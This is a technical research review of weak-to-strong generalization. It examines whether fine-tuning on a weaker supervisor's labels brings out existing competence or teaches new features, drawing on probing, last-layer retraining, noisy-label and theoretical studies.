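Fine-tuning plausibly strengthens two kinds of feature. The supervisor is right more often than not, so most of the training signal rewards features that separate right answers from wrong ones. The rest rewards features that predict the supervisor's mistakes. A head trained on weak labels gives weight to both, while a probe trained on true labels can ignore the second.

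This procedure is useful only for diagnosis, because anyone with true labels for the whole training set could fine-tune on them and reach 82%. A more interesting case is having many weak labels and a few correct ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) fine-tuned models first on weak labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B and then on correct labels, with each weak label costing a tenth as much as a correct one. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets up to $64, and buying only correct labels worked best from $1,024 upwards. Between $256 and $512, many weak labels plus some correct ones worked best. In that range, training on weak labels first seems to help the model make better use of the few correct ones.

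Burns and colleagues suggested a version that needs no true labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels would make the task more linear, and a probe-based method for learning from weak labels would then find the right direction. The second step would need more than ordinary logistic regression, because a new probe fitted to the same weak labels could relearn the old head.

### Other explanations for the six points

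Burns and colleagues probed only the final activations. Perhaps a middle layer of the original model already represented the answers as linearly as the final layer did after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning carried that information forward to the final layer. Fine-tuning would still improve the model's output, but a probe on the right layer could have had the same benefit without it.

The control is to fit probes on true labels at every layer, before and after fine-tuning, and to choose the best layer using validation data. If the best layer of the original model already reaches 78%, fine-tuning only moved the information between layers. This is possible, since EleutherAI got slightly better results from middle layers. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) also reports benefits from probing intermediate representations, including some inside a transformer's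 blocks. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* instead reports mainly final-layer results, arguing that the final layer gathers the context a prediction needs.

The information might also have been present in a nonlinear form. Suppose the right answer is "yes" whenever two features have the same sign. The answer then depends on the sign of their product, which no weighted sum of the two features can express. Fine-tuning could add the product as a new feature, and a linear probe would then succeed.

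One test would be to train a small two-layer network on the original activations with true labels. If it reached 78%, the model already contained the information the task requires before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made that information linearly readable. A two-layer probe can also learn more of the task itself than a linear probe can, so the test needs a baseline, such as the same probe trained on a much weaker model's activations.

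Besides providing weak labels, the first stage exposed the model to thousands of texts from the task, in the task's own format, and that exposure alone might have improved the features. The correct labels in the second stage are a weaker objection, since the 72% probe was also trained on correct labels.

In experiments with ChatGPT preference data, Burns and colleagues improved weak-to-strong generalization with extra training that used no weak labels. They first trained the strong model to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring which replies people had preferred. This raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model got the same extra training. The text itself may have added useful knowledge, because some of the replies came from people or stronger models.

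The matching control for the 78% result is to fine-tune the model on the same texts without the weak labels, either by predicting the next word or by using labels for an unrelated task, and then train a probe on true labels as before. If that probe also reached 78%, the weak labels would not have contributed to the result.

### Retraining the last layer after biased training

Burns and colleagues linked their result to an earlier one about spurious correlations. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained image classifiers on biased data, then replaced the last layer with one fitted on a smaller, balanced set. The procedure is almost the same, and Kirichenko and colleagues ran some of the controls missing from the language experiment.

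One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains pictures of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In training, the background matches the bird 95% of the time. They scored each classifier by its accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as waterbirds on land. In a version where the background always matched, the classifier got 38.4% of its worst group right. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same classifier scored 94%. It had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

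Their other image benchmark was CelebA, where the task is to tell whether a person in a photograph has blond hair. Blond men make up 1% of the training data. The table shows accuracy on the worst group for both datasets, using networks pretrained on ImageNet unless noted.

| Network | Last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then biased training | Original | 74.9% | 46.9% |
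| Pretrained only | Refitted on balanced data | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Biased training from scratch | Refitted on balanced data | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| Pretrained, then biased training | Refitted on balanced data | 92.9% | 88.3% |

The second and fourth rows correspond to the 72% and 78% probes. Biased training improved the features by about 4 points on Waterbirds and 15 on CelebA, but the improvement was not visible with the original last layer on either dataset.

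The datasets also differ in the row without pretraining. On Waterbirds, which has only about 4,800 training images, a network trained from scratch had poor features, so most of the useful ones must have come from pretraining. On CelebA, biased training alone produced better features than pretraining alone. A similar row in the language experiment would show whether the six points depended on what the strong model had learned in pretraining.

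Refitting lowered average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. So the original last layer was good at the task it was trained on, just as a head that copies the supervisor is good at predicting weak labels.

Kirichenko and colleagues also ran the unrelated-task control, using images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was easy to learn, and the bottom half showed a harder pair of classes. They trained a network on the top halves alone, then fitted a new last layer to classify the bottom halves. The new layer reached 92.5% accuracy on a second pair of digits and 92.1% on clothing, but only 61.4% on cars and trucks. A probe can therefore score above 90% on a task that the network was never trained on.

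Training on both halves with a strong but imperfect correlation (95% or 99%) gave better features than this on all three tasks. With a perfect correlation, it gave clearly better features only on the digits. A few examples that broke the correlation were apparently enough to make the network learn the harder feature. By analogy, weak labels may improve features mostly through the examples where the supervisor's answer differs from the one its shortcut predicts.

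The analogy is limited because all the labels in these experiments were correct, and the bias came from which examples were in the training set. A weak supervisor mislabels some examples, so training on its labels can actively reward the wrong feature.

The 78% could be an underestimate if Burns and colleagues fitted their final probe to the same examples they used for fine-tuning. Refitting the last layer on images the network had already trained on gave 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, while refitting it on held-out images gave 92.9% and 88.3%.

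### Networks that memorised wrong labels

Two studies of networks that had memorised random errors provide evidence from labels that really are wrong. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained image classifiers from scratch after replacing between 20% and 100% of the labels with random ones. Most of the networks learned to reproduce nearly all of their training labels, and their accuracy on new images dropped. The study tested whether the errors had ruined the networks' internal features or only the readout of those features.

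Ketha and Ramaswamy probed networks trained on corrupted labels, which Alain and Bengio had avoided doing because they expected the measurements to be "entirely meaningless". Ketha and Ramaswamy's probe takes the activations of all training images with a given label, finds the directions along which they vary most, and assigns a new image to the class whose directions fit it best. Although the probe also used the corrupted labels, it outperformed the network on at least one layer in all but one case.

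A probe rebuilt with true labels usually did better still. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the largest improvement over the network's own accuracy was 65% with corrupted labels and 338% with true ones. These are relative improvements, which can be very large when the network's own accuracy is low. Even so, the probe's accuracy clearly depends on both the features and the labels used to read them.

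The kind of readout also matters. In a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) proved that their original probe is quadratic and built a linear one that keeps only one direction per class. The linear probe was often better, especially with many wrong labels. But in the early layers of ResNet-18, the most modern network they tested, the quadratic probe was much better. In such a case, a linear probe would make fine-tuning look more useful than it is.

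Both probes outperformed logistic regression on many layers. As the network went on to memorise the wrong labels and its performance declined, logistic regression usually declined with it on at least one or two layers. Ketha and Ramaswamy suspect that this is because logistic regression is fitted to the corrupted labels, whereas their probes only describe where each class lies. Li and colleagues' class prototypes, which also store one vector per class, had a similar advantage over ordinary probes on CLIP's features.

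They then copied the linear probe's class directions into the network's output layer. In most cases this made the network more accurate on new images, without further training or true labels. ResNet-18 was again the main exception. Burns and colleagues suggested something similar, in which the weak labels first shape the features and a different kind of readout then recovers more from them.

It worked at least partly because the errors were random. Suppose a yes/no task has equally common classes whose average activations are $m_+$ and $m_-$, and that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels in each class is flipped at random. The difference between the average activations of examples labelled "yes" and "no" is then

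$$(1-2\varepsilon)(m_+ - m_-)$$

With 30% of labels wrong, this difference is 40% of its true length but still points in the right direction. If a supervisor gets a particular kind of example wrong, the difference can point in a different direction, and this kind of readout would repeat the error.

The quadratic probe also scored well above chance on the random features of untrained networks. With many labels corrupted, the probe on some early layers of an untrained ResNet-18 beat the best accuracy that the network reached at any point in training. So a probe's advantage over a network's output doesn't prove that training built the features. None of these studies included transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

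### When fine-tuning makes features worse

Fine-tuning can also damage features that were already good. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probing on ten image benchmarks, using true labels. On images like those in training, fine-tuning was 85% accurate on average and the probe 83%. On images of a different kind, such as sketches when the training images were photographs, fine-tuning scored 59% and the probe 66%.

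Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features only in directions that occur in the training data. Suppose a model computes one feature, $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, and multiplies it by a head $v$. The correct answer is $2x_1+2x_2$, and pretraining has found a perfect feature, with $b_1=b_2=1$, but $x_2$ is zero in every training example.

A linear probe leaves the feature fixed and learns $v=2$, which is right for every input. Fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together, but $b_2$ gets no training signal and stays at 1. If $v$ starts at zero and the steps are very small, training ends at about $v=1.25$ and $b_1=1.6$. Their product is 2, so the model fits the training examples. But it multiplies $x_2$ by 1.25 instead of 2, so it is wrong whenever $x_2$ is nonzero.

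Kumar and colleagues fixed this by training a probe first and then fine-tuning from it. In the example, the head would start at 2 and the training error would already be zero, so the feature would not move. On their benchmarks, probing and then fine-tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 point on familiar kinds of images and 10 points on unfamiliar ones. The problem mainly arises when the pretrained features are good and the new data differ a lot from the training data. With worse features or a smaller difference, ordinary fine-tuning could beat a probe on the new data too.

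Burns and colleagues found that probing and then fine-tuning with weak labels did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning. This is consistent with Kumar and colleagues, whose results suggest a gain of only about a point when the test examples are of the same kind as the training examples, as they were in the language tasks. Starting from a good head also can't protect against wrong labels, since a probe trained on weak labels may already reproduce some of the supervisor's mistakes.

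Burns and colleagues also tried LoRA, which limits the change to each layer's weights to a small number of directions, and found no improvement across a range of restrictions. If copying the supervisor took a more complicated change than learning the task, a tight enough restriction should have blocked the copying and raised accuracy. Burns and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary and did not fully tune each method. EleutherAI's fine-tuned students all used LoRA and still beat their supervisor, so a restricted change is enough to produce some gain.

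Given the evidence on distortion, the 78% result shows only that weak labels made the right answers easier to decode with a linear probe on questions like those in training. On harder or unfamiliar questions, where weak supervision would matter most, the same fine-tuning could have left the features unchanged or made the model worse at reading them.

### Learning a feature that was not there

If fine-tuning improves features, it may be creating new ones from the weak labels instead of bringing out features the model already had. Oh et al. proved that a student with no pretraining can learn features from weak labels.

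Each input in their model has three parts. One can carry an easy signal about the class, another can carry a hard signal, and the third is noise. An easy signal always points the same way for a given class. A hard signal can appear with either a plus or a minus sign for the same class, so a linear supervisor can only guess when an input has only a hard signal. In their simulation, 30% of inputs were like this. The supervisor should get about half of those wrong, for an accuracy of 85%, and it scored 85.1%.

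The student is a two-layer network that trains only its first layer, whereas a probe trains only a readout on top of fixed features. The student learns the hard signals from inputs that contain both an easy and a hard signal, which play the same role as the overlap examples in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. Some first-layer units learn the plus version of the hard signals and others learn the minus version, and the student can then classify inputs on which its supervisor could only guess.

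When training data are scarce, the outcome depends on

$$\frac{n\,p^2\,\lVert\nu\rVert^4}{\sigma^4 d}$$

where $n$ is the number of weak labels, $p$ the share of inputs with both types of signal, $\lVert\nu\rVert$ the strength of the hard signal, $\sigma$ the strength of the noise and $d$ the number of dimensions. Above a certain constant, the student's error is close to zero even after it has fitted every wrong label. Below a similar constant, it still gets a substantial share of the hard-only inputs wrong. Because $p$ is squared, doubling the share of mixed inputs cuts the number of labels needed to a quarter.

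In the simulation, the student roughly matched its supervisor's accuracy with 75 weak labels and clearly exceeded it with 2,000. A test on altered images of handwritten digits gave weaker evidence that more labels help. The student was 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and only 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. Its accuracy also varied by 1 to 4 points between runs.

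This student had no prior knowledge to elicit, so a gain from weak-label fine-tuning is not, on its own, evidence that the strong model had already learned the task.

### Knowing where to look

Awano and Suzuki studied the case between these extremes, in which the strong model starts with the right subspace but not the right direction within it. The task is to predict a reward that is a sum of parts, one for each skill, and each part depends on the input only along a single direction $\theta$.

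In the simulation, inputs had 1,024 dimensions and the subspace had 128. The strong model's units for the target skill started in random directions within the subspace. Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have an alignment of about $1/\sqrt{128}$, or 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match. After 10,000 training steps on the weak model's outputs, the units that met the theorem's starting conditions had reached an alignment of about 0.95.

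The proof follows this alignment, $z$, from step to step. Early in training it grows roughly as

$$z_{t+1} \approx (1+\eta c)\,z_t$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ is a positive constant for units that start with suitable signs. A small initial alignment therefore grows exponentially. The main danger is that the unit drifts out of the subspace, and much of the proof shows that this drift stays small. The number of steps grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$, where $s$ is the dimension of the subspace, and doesn't depend on the 1,024 dimensions of the input except through slowly growing factors.

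A linear probe on this model's frozen features would do very badly. The simulation's target is a fourth-degree polynomial, and the correlation between a unit's fourth-degree part and the target is the fourth power of their alignment. This correlation is about 0.00006 before training and 0.81 afterwards. The captured share would be close to zero, even though pretraining had ruled out most of the possible directions.

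The difference between eliciting and learning is therefore a matter of degree. If the subspace had one dimension, pretraining would already have found the feature, and a readout would be enough. If it had all 1,024, pretraining would have contributed nothing, as with Oh and colleagues' student. With a subspace between these sizes, the strong model's prior knowledge reduces the number of examples it needs, and it learns the rest from the weak labels.

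The theorem guarantees alignment only to within an error at least as large as the weak model's own, so it doesn't prove that the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor on the target skill. The student's advantage is that it learns this skill while keeping others that the supervisor lacks. Awano and Suzuki contrast this with ordinary training on correct labels, which in their simulation pulled units for a second skill toward the target, to an alignment of about 0.8. But that training also used different inputs and did not apply the same transformation to the labels, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer weak labels to correct ones.

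Awano and Suzuki also assume the prior knowledge instead of deriving it. They cite evidence that language models represent concepts in low-dimensional subspaces, but their network starts with its units already sorted by skill, and nearly all of its training inputs come from the right subspace. Their proof covers only the first layer and a restricted class of reward functions. They don't show how to train the output layer without losing the other skills, which matters here because Burns and colleagues' fine-tuned model fell short at the output layer.

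Experiments on two-layer networks can show that each of these mechanisms is possible, but not which one produced the six points in a model from the GPT-4 family. A more direct test could fine-tune two networks with the same architecture, one pretrained and one with random weights, on the same weak labels and count how many labels each needs before a true-label probe reaches a given accuracy. If pretraining had narrowed the search, the pretrained network should need far fewer. Kirichenko and colleagues' results on Waterbirds and CelebA suggest that the answer would vary by task.

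## Can frozen activations predict whether weak supervision will work?

If the strong model already has the competence that weak labels bring out, measurements taken before it trains on those labels should predict how well it will learn from them. Two studies have tested this. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao and colleagues kept the supervisor fixed and varied the strong model, using copies saved during pretraining. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman varied the supervisor instead.

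### Following a model through pretraining

Yao and colleagues used 154 checkpoints (saved copies) of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models. The supervisors were 1-billion-parameter models from the same families. The task was to tell preferred replies from rejected ones in two datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Each dataset had 4,000 examples with true labels, 4,000 for the supervisor to label and 4,000 for testing.

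At the earliest checkpoints, the strong model did not beat its supervisor. Its accuracy then rose before fluctuating around a plateau. For Pythia, the failure lasted for roughly the first 15 checkpoints. EleutherAI saved Pythia checkpoints more often at the start of training, so the 15th comes only about 4,000 steps into a run of 143,000. Weak supervision therefore began to work when pretraining was about 3% complete.

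At each checkpoint, they also fitted a true-label probe to the last token's activations. The accuracy of the final-layer probe followed a similar course. The table compares it with evaluation loss, which measures how well the checkpoint predicts ordinary text, as a predictor of the student's accuracy over the first 50 checkpoints. R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for. The rank correlation measures only how similarly the predictor and student accuracy rank the checkpoints. It is negative for loss, but the table omits the minus sign.

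| Model and dataset | Probe, R² | Loss, R² | Probe, rank correlation | Loss, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Yao and colleagues describe the probe as a substantially better predictor than loss. The average R² values support this (0.64 against 0.36), although loss does slightly better for OLMo on helpfulness. The average rank correlations are much closer, at 0.60 for the probe and 0.52 for loss. The shape of the loss curve may explain part of the probe's lead in R². Loss falls steeply at the start of pretraining and slowly afterwards, so a straight line may fit it badly even if loss ranks the checkpoints well.

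### Was the student itself a probe?

These correlations mean different things depending on how Yao and colleagues trained the student, and their descriptions conflict. In the main text, they report the accuracy of a linear head "attached to the frozen backbone", which would make the student a weak-label probe. In the appendix, they describe fine-tuning the models for one pass over the data with a learning rate of 0.00001.

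If the study trained only the head, it correlates two probes that read the same activations, one trained on weak labels and the other on true labels. Both would score about 50% at a checkpoint whose activations contain nothing about the task, and both would tend to rise as the activations improved. A high correlation would therefore provide very little evidence about fine-tuning.

Yao and colleagues probably fine-tuned the whole model. Their learning rate of 0.00001 is typical of full fine-tuning and very low for a probe. Xue and colleagues used the same rate, also for one pass, when they updated all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, but they trained linear classifiers on text embeddings at 0.01 for 200 passes. Yao and colleagues also mention months of computation, far more than fitting heads to stored activations should take. They compare weak-to-strong training to a nonlinear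 kind of probing that moves through the model's parameters, which would be an odd description of fitting a linear head. This evidence isn't conclusive, and it doesn't explain the phrase about the frozen backbone.

### How much the early checkpoints matter

Even if the students were fine-tuned models, the correlation could have a simple cause. Almost all of a language model's abilities improve early in pretraining, including grammar, factual knowledge and understanding of prompts, so any two will correlate strongly across early checkpoints even if neither depends on the other. Of Pythia's first 50 checkpoints, 11 come from the first 512 training steps, when the model has hardly begun to learn language.

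A few very poor checkpoints can produce a high R² on their own. Suppose 10 early checkpoints score around 50% on both measures and 40 later ones score around 70%. Also suppose that within each group, the two measures vary independently with a standard deviation of two points. R² would be about 0.89 and the rank correlation about 0.48, but the probe would be useless for choosing between any two later checkpoints.

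The published figures show some signs of this. For OLMo on harmlessness, an R² of 0.56 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.75, but the rank correlation is only 0.39. Both Pythia results show a similar but smaller gap. The rank correlation of 0.76 for Pythia on harmlessness is higher than two separate clusters alone would produce, so the probe may also have had some predictive value within the later group.

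Yao and colleagues report p-values as low as 10⁻²⁵, but these were calculated as if the 50 checkpoints were independent. Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so the evidence is much weaker than the p-values suggest. A stricter test would use only the checkpoints on the plateau, where general progress has slowed and both measures still fluctuate.

### A head start in the right direction

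Yao and colleagues also have a theoretical argument that pretraining is necessary. In their mathematical model, the correct answer depends on the input only through a single direction $v_*$, and the student adjusts its own direction $w$. Pretraining supplies the starting point, which is the direction along which the inputs vary most. If $w$ is close enough to $v_*$, the average gradient $g$ of the weak-label loss satisfies

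$$g\cdot(w-v_*) \;\ge\; \mu\,\lVert w-v_*\rVert^2 - \phi\,\lVert w-v_*\rVert$$

where $\mu$ measures how strongly the loss pulls the student toward the truth and $\phi$ limits how much the supervisor's bias can distort that pull. While the distance to the truth is greater than $\phi/\mu$, the right side is positive, so small training steps bring the student closer on average. Below that distance the bias can cancel the pull, and progress stalls. This gives the same pattern of improvement and plateau as the checkpoints.

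In a high-dimensional space, a random starting direction is almost at right angles to $v_*$. From there, the student fails to learn even from true labels if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The proof guarantees success only when the student starts within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of $v_*$, depending on the activation function, but in simulations it could start about 50 degrees away and still succeed.

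Some of those simulations are weaker evidence than they look. Students that started with an alignment to the truth of 0.7 or 0.9 finished well ahead of their supervisor, but the supervisor's alignment was 0.5, so they were already ahead before training on any weak labels. In a more useful simulation, the student started further from the truth than its supervisor and still overtook it at suitable learning rates. A good starting point therefore helped, but didn't determine the outcome by itself.

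### Comparing tasks within one model

One way to remove the effect of general progress is to compare tasks within a single fully pretrained model. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, did this for 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, using 70 relations and correct labels.

A relation might link each place to its continent. Mehri and Schütze replaced the continents with arbitrary words, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia, and fine-tuned all of a model's weights on some of the places. They then tested whether the model answered "crab" for European places it had not seen in fine-tuning. Because the words are arbitrary, the model can succeed only by using what it already knows about the places.

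Within each model, a linear probe's accuracy at predicting the original answers from the pretrained activations had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new places. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model could state the original facts, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples, and how often the places or other subjects appear in pretraining text. The model's ability to state the facts was a poorer predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74.

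The probe also predicted some of the fine-tuned models' mistakes. When a model gave a wrong word, Mehri and Schütze translated it back to the original answer it stood for. That answer was among the probe's top three for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the wrong answers among the examples. This suggests that fine-tuning built on the same structure that the probe read.

These results are better evidence than the checkpoint correlations that linear readability matters in its own right. But because they use correct labels, they don't test whether a student can avoid learning a weak supervisor's mistakes. In the earlier example with long prompts, the strong model's true-label probe is the same for both supervisors, but only one supervisor's labels produce a probe that is more accurate than the labels themselves. A forecast therefore also needs information about the supervisor.

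### What the supervisor misses

Xue and colleagues derived a forecast from both models' representations. Their theory covers linear heads on frozen features, trained with squared error. For each model, they take the activations for $n$ examples, keep the principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) and compute a kernel $K$. This is an $n \times n$ table whose entries measure how similar each pair of examples looks to the model. From the kernel they define

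$$P = \frac{K}{n}\left(\frac{K}{n}+\beta I\right)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ is set mainly by the strength of regularisation. Multiplying a list of labels by $P$ gives roughly the part of those labels that the model can learn. A pattern that is nine times as strong in the kernel as $\beta$ keeps 90% of its size, and a pattern a ninth as strong as $\beta$ keeps 10%.

Let $P_w$ belong to the weak model, $P_s$ to the strong one, and $y$ be the list of true labels. Then $(I-P_w)y$ is the part of the truth that the supervisor misses. Multiplying by $P_s$ keeps only what the strong model could have learned. The theorem says that, with enough data and under fairly general conditions on the features,

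$$\text{prediction gap} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\lVert P_s(I-P_w)\,y\rVert^2$$

The prediction gap is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the same strong model trained on true labels. If the supervisor misses a pattern that the strong model can represent, the student learns to miss it too. A larger overlap between the patterns the supervisor misses and those the strong model can represent can therefore make weak supervision worse. Errors in patterns that the strong model doesn't represent prominently have little effect on new examples, even if the student fits those errors in training.

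In one of their examples, the correct answer $y$ is a random number with variance 1. The strong model (the student) has $y$ as its main feature, and the weak model (the supervisor) has a noisy version, $\sqrt{0.6}\,y+\sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is independent noise with the same variance. The supervisor's best prediction is then about $0.6y+0.49\zeta$. Its mean squared error is about 0.40, with $0.4^2$ from the missing part of $y$ and $0.49^2$ from the noise. The student has no prominent feature for the noise, so it learns $0.6y$ and its error is 0.16. It can't recover the missing $0.4y$ because the supervisor's labels include only $0.6y$.

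Dong and colleagues found that students do better when they share fewer features with their supervisors. That finding concerns random errors in the directions that both models represent, whereas the prediction gap comes from what the supervisor does not represent.

### A forecast without labels

The formula for the gap contains the true labels, which Xue and colleagues removed by taking the worst case over all possible labels. The resulting measure is the operator norm $\lVert P_s(I-P_w)\rVert_{\text{op}}$, the largest factor by which the matrix $P_s(I-P_w)$ can stretch any list of labels. Computing it requires only the two models' activations on unlabelled examples. A lower value should mean a more accurate student.

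The worst case can be much worse than the actual case. In the example above, the squared measure is 0.40, the same as the supervisor's own error, so the resulting bound can't show that the student improved. A tighter version, which multiplies by $P_s$ again on the right, gives exactly 0.16. In the experiments, the two versions ranked supervisors about equally well.

For molecular properties and two sets of moral judgements, the students were heads on fixed embeddings. For the other three language tasks (science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension), they were fully fine-tuned copies of Qwen-7B. The five language tasks involved 52 models. The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in all three sets of experiments, and it reflected differences between supervisors that their size did not. For example, one small molecular model was a better supervisor than a model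 twice its width, probably because it had trained for longer.

The Qwen-7B experiments matter most here because they test whether frozen activations can predict the outcome of full fine-tuning. Xue and colleagues used activations from across the pretrained model's layers, since final-layer embeddings gave worse predictions. They also tried 98 combinations of settings for each dataset and reported the best one. That choice requires knowing how the students performed, so the predictions depended partly on labels. But tuning does not explain the whole result, because even the worst combination gave a correlation of about 0.6 on each of the three datasets.

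For the moral judgements, the researchers chose the settings using half of the supervisors and tested them on the other half. Over 20 random splits, the average rank correlation was 0.89 on one dataset and 0.67 on the other. The standard deviations were 0.16 and 0.20, so a forecast based on a single split could be quite poor.

The measure has a more basic limitation as a test of whether the strong model already had the competence. If the strong model's activations contain nothing useful, $P_s$ is zero and so is the measure. Zero is its best possible value, reached here because weak and true labels produce equally useless students. Xue and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing supervisors for one capable strong model at a time. The measure also has the same value for any set of labels on the same examples, so it can't distinguish a task the strong model knows from one it doesn't.

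The measure predicts the student's error, not its gain over the supervisor. If the weak model's feature in the example contained 90% signal instead of 60%, the supervisor's error would be 0.10 and the student's 0.01. The measure would correctly rank this supervisor higher, although the gain would fall from 0.24 to 0.09. Since accurate supervisors usually produce accurate students, a demanding test would check whether adding the measure improves predictions based on the supervisor's accuracy alone.

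### From correlation to cause

The most direct way to test whether activations determine the result of fine-tuning is to change them. Yang and Park (2026) did this in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, using correct labels and a small artificial world. They trained 278 transformers on the same statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, changing only the random seed. The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using cities either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

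Linear probes on the pretrained models partly predicted which ones would later generalize best. The 10% of models with the best probe scores included 7 of the 15 that generalized best, while the 10% with the lowest loss included only 2. But about three quarters of the models in the top 10% by probe score were not among those 15.

Yang and Park then trained two poor models to match the activations of one of the best, and kept that constraint during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose to 27% and 28%. Training them to match the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7%. Activations therefore had a causal effect on the results of fine-tuning. But the procedure copied whole activation vectors, including any structure a linear probe can't read, so it doesn't show that the linearly readable part was responsible.

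In the Pythia and OLMo experiments, weak labels produced a gain only after the right answers had become partly readable from the activations. Readability is therefore a plausible precondition for weak supervision to work in such models and tasks, but not a universal one. In Awano and Suzuki's mathematical model, a linear probe would be almost useless before training, yet the student still learns the right feature from weak labels.

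Even if probe results predicted the gain from fine-tuning perfectly, that wouldn't show that the readout accounts for the gain. Suppose weak-label probes at three checkpoints beat the supervisor by 1, 2 and 3 points, and fine-tuning beats it by 4, 8 and 12. The correlation between the probe and fine-tuning gains is 1, but the probe captures only a quarter of the fine-tuning gain at every checkpoint.

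## What does a probe result show about where the competence is?

A student trained on weak labels could get its competence from three places, and each predicts something about the five conditions:

- The strong model already represents the right answers in linear form, and weak labels only have to pick out the direction. A probe should then do about as well as fine-tuning, whether the labels are weak or true. Fine-tuning on weak labels should not improve a true-label probe.
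- The strong model has the knowledge but must compute or route it differently before a linear readout can use it. Probes should then fall well short of fine-tuning with either kind of label, and a true-label probe should improve after weak-label fine-tuning.
- The labels supply the information. If using it takes new features, the pattern should be the same as for knowledge that needs rerouting. If the existing features are enough, a probe should match fine-tuning, as though the answers had been there all along.

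In Burns and colleagues' averages, fine-tuning beat the probe by ten points when both used true labels, so linear features can't be the whole explanation for their tasks. But the five conditions can't show whether fine-tuning rerouted knowledge the model already had or added new information, because either would improve the features.

The competence can also come from both pretraining and the weak model. In Awano and Suzuki's mathematical model, pretraining supplies the subspace and the weak model supplies the exact direction. The theory assumes that the weak model has already learned this direction almost perfectly.

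### Can a probe learn the task by itself?

A probe on a few thousand activations has a few thousand adjustable weights. If the activations record which words a film review contains, the probe can give "superb" a positive weight and "dull" a negative one. It would then classify reviews well even if the model had no representation of sentiment.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can learn by memorising. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then gave every distinct word a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same probes on those tags. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so a probe can succeed on this control task only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. They defined a probe's selectivity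 as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Activations | Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

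The two probes on the first layer were almost equally accurate, but the neural network also memorised most of the random tags, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The untrained layers came within 0.3 points of ELMo's second layer on the real task, but their selectivity was more than ten points lower because they make individual words easier to recognise, which makes random tags easier to memorise.

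Linear probes were the most selective, but they still memorised a lot. Restricting the linear probe's weights to ten dimensions raised its selectivity to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points. Early stopping, which Burns and colleagues used in place of a penalty in their main probing experiment, had little effect on selectivity for parts of speech.

### Control tasks for weak labels

Most weak-to-strong tasks ask a yes/no question about a whole text, and each text appears only once. If an experimenter gave every text a random label, no probe could beat 50% on new texts, however well it memorised. Shuffled labels are still a useful check for leaks between training and test data. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of chance on a task about odd and even counts, while probes trained on the unshuffled labels were almost perfect.

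The control task needs a recurring feature to measure memorisation, such as the proposed answer in a set of science questions. The experimenter gives each distinct answer a random label, so every question with the proposed answer "oxygen" might be labelled "yes". The experimenter then flips some labels to match the supervisor's error rate.

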